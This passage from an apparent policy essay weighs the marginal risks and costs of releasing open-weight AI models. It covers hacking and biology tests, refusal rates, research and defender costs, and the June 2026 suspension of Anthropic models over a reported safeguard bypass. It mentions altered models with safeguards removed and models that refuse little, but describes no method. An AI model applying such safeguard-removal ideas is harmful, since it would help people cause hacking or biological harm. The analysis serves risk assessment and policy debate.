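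A low count of altered models wouldn't be very comforting either, because nobody needs to alter a model that already complies. AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. It would be more useful to know how often people download altered versions of the few most capable models, and whether those versions are better at a dangerous task than the originals.

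### Biology: old tests and thin new ones

In worst-case tests in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss on biology and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. In biology, it did slightly better than other open models of the time, but not by enough to advance what such models could do.

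This was a proper test of marginal risk, with the safeguards off and two baselines. But its finding that gpt-oss added little risk is almost no evidence about the open models of late 2026, because open models have since become more capable. By CAISI's measure, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released four months after gpt-oss.

Newer tests mostly measure refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, and SaferAI found that the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. A low refusal rate matters mainly for people who use the hosted version, and it doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

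AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks, and that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones overall. Together these findings suggest that open models have reached expert level on such tasks or soon will. But the overall gap may not apply to biology, and AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other fields.

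Making a weapon also takes much more than answering an expert's questions. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies were far weaker than today's, so the finding may no longer hold. The point about obstacles probably does, because a model can't supply materials or hands-on skill.

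The uncertainty is much greater for biology than for hacking, and the possible harm is worse. The choice of a default is therefore unusually important, and the marginal-risk method doesn't provide one.

### What restriction costs researchers

Even AISI, which warns about the risks of open models, says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's built-in filters can ruin a study. One team had to use models without filters to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

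How much a limit on only the newest models would hinder research is harder to estimate. The marginal-risk method applies here too, because researchers who can't download this month's best model still have last year's. An older model is usually enough for studying how language models store facts, but it may not be enough for testing whether a safeguard holds in a very capable model. The experiments with data filtering and tamper resistance are weakest on that second question, so a restriction could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it.

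Supervised access to the weights on the company's machines would reduce the loss, but it would suit an established institute better than a student with an unusual idea.

### What it costs defenders

Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, not only the companies that Anthropic selects. Price also affects who can use these tools. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. A volunteer who maintains a popular program might check all of it at DeepSeek's price but only a fraction at Opus 4.5's, though attackers benefit from the lower price too.

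Open models are useful for finding security flaws, but they are not the best at it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep on a common type of website flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. The software around a model seems to matter at least as much as whether its weights are open, so a defender limited to a slightly weaker model could make up some of the loss with better tools.

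Defenders can also find many flaws with a model that is kept closed. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, about four times as many as Z.AI and its partners had found with GLM models by August. Both figures come from the companies themselves and may not count the same things. But restriction hinders defenders who aren't given access, as Hugging Face discovered when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

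### What it costs customers: the June suspension

The best-known case of dependence on a supplier came in June 2026, when customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. Fortune dates the shutdown to late on Friday 12 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days later.

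The reason for the order is less certain, because the public account comes from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

Users of an open model could not have lost it this way, but the suspension doesn't show that every model should be open. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers probably had to use a weaker model rather than none. To guard against such an interruption, a hospital or bank needs a capable open model that it can run itself, but that model doesn't have to be the most capable one available.

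The episode also shows that governments have treated closed and open releases unevenly. The Commerce Department acted over a suspected weakness in a closed model's safeguards. Four days later, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open model. It was weaker at hacking, but its safeguards barely hindered that use, and no American order could recall it.

### The American government's 2024 assessment

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open model weights at that time. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, much as Kapoor and colleagues had done. The NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore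 recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be prepared to act, possibly by limiting access.

Newer evidence has made the NTIA's account of hacking out of date. In 2024 officials had to guess how an open model might help an attacker. They now have repeated tests by two governments, a measured gap, and a demonstration against a browser that about 200 million people use. They also have better evidence of the benefits, since open models have helped find thousands of flaws and investigate a real attack.

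The NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence is still about right for biology, but the older evidence is less reassuring now that the models have improved so much. The harm from fake sexual images was already clear in 2024, but limiting future releases would not have affected the models abusers were already using.

The NTIA's plan is less outdated than the facts it was based on. AISI and CAISI now do much of the monitoring the plan called for. But that monitoring is not yet linked to action, because neither institute has specified in its published assessments what result would justify asking a developer to restrict a release.

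### Measurements that would change minds

People who favour open release should become more cautious if investigators start tracing serious attacks to private copies of open models, particularly attacks by people whom a closed model had already refused. Police and incident-response companies could collect this evidence by recording which AI tools they find on the attackers' machines in every major case. Even a few hundred cases would be better than arguing from a lack of evidence, as people do now.

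If harm stayed flat for a year or more after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, supporters of restriction should be somewhat less worried. The right measure of harm is losses from attacks, or the number of flaws that criminals exploited before users received a fix. The number of disclosed flaws is less suitable because it can rise when researchers get better at finding them. The comparison would also need to account for defenders' growing use of AI and for attacks that used closed models.

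In biology, the decisive experiment would give novices a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as a dangerous one. One group would use an open model with its safeguards removed, a second would use a closed model with safeguards in place, and a third would have only the internet. If the first group did no better than the second, publishing the weights would add little to what people could already do with the closed model. If the first group did much better than both others, the case for keeping such models closed would rest on evidence rather than speculation. The organisers would have to repeat the test as models improved.

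Advocates of staged release also need to show that defenders use the extra time. One could judge Z.AI's two-week delay by counting how many of the 2,383 flaws then under embargo had a repair installed on most affected computers when the weights appeared, and estimating how many more would have had one after three months. If the share barely rose with time, a longer delay would only postpone the benefits of open release. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers can shorten the dangerous period by keeping repairs private until they are ready to distribute them.

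The losses caused by restriction should be studied in the same way. A survey of Anthropic's customers could establish what they lost in the 19 days without Fable 5 and what they used instead. Research funders could ask applicants which studies they had dropped or weakened because they lacked model weights, and whether an older open model or supervised access would have been enough. If most said yes, keeping a few models closed would do little harm to research. If the abandoned studies were mainly tests of safeguards on the most capable models, the restriction would be reducing safety as well as inconveniencing researchers.
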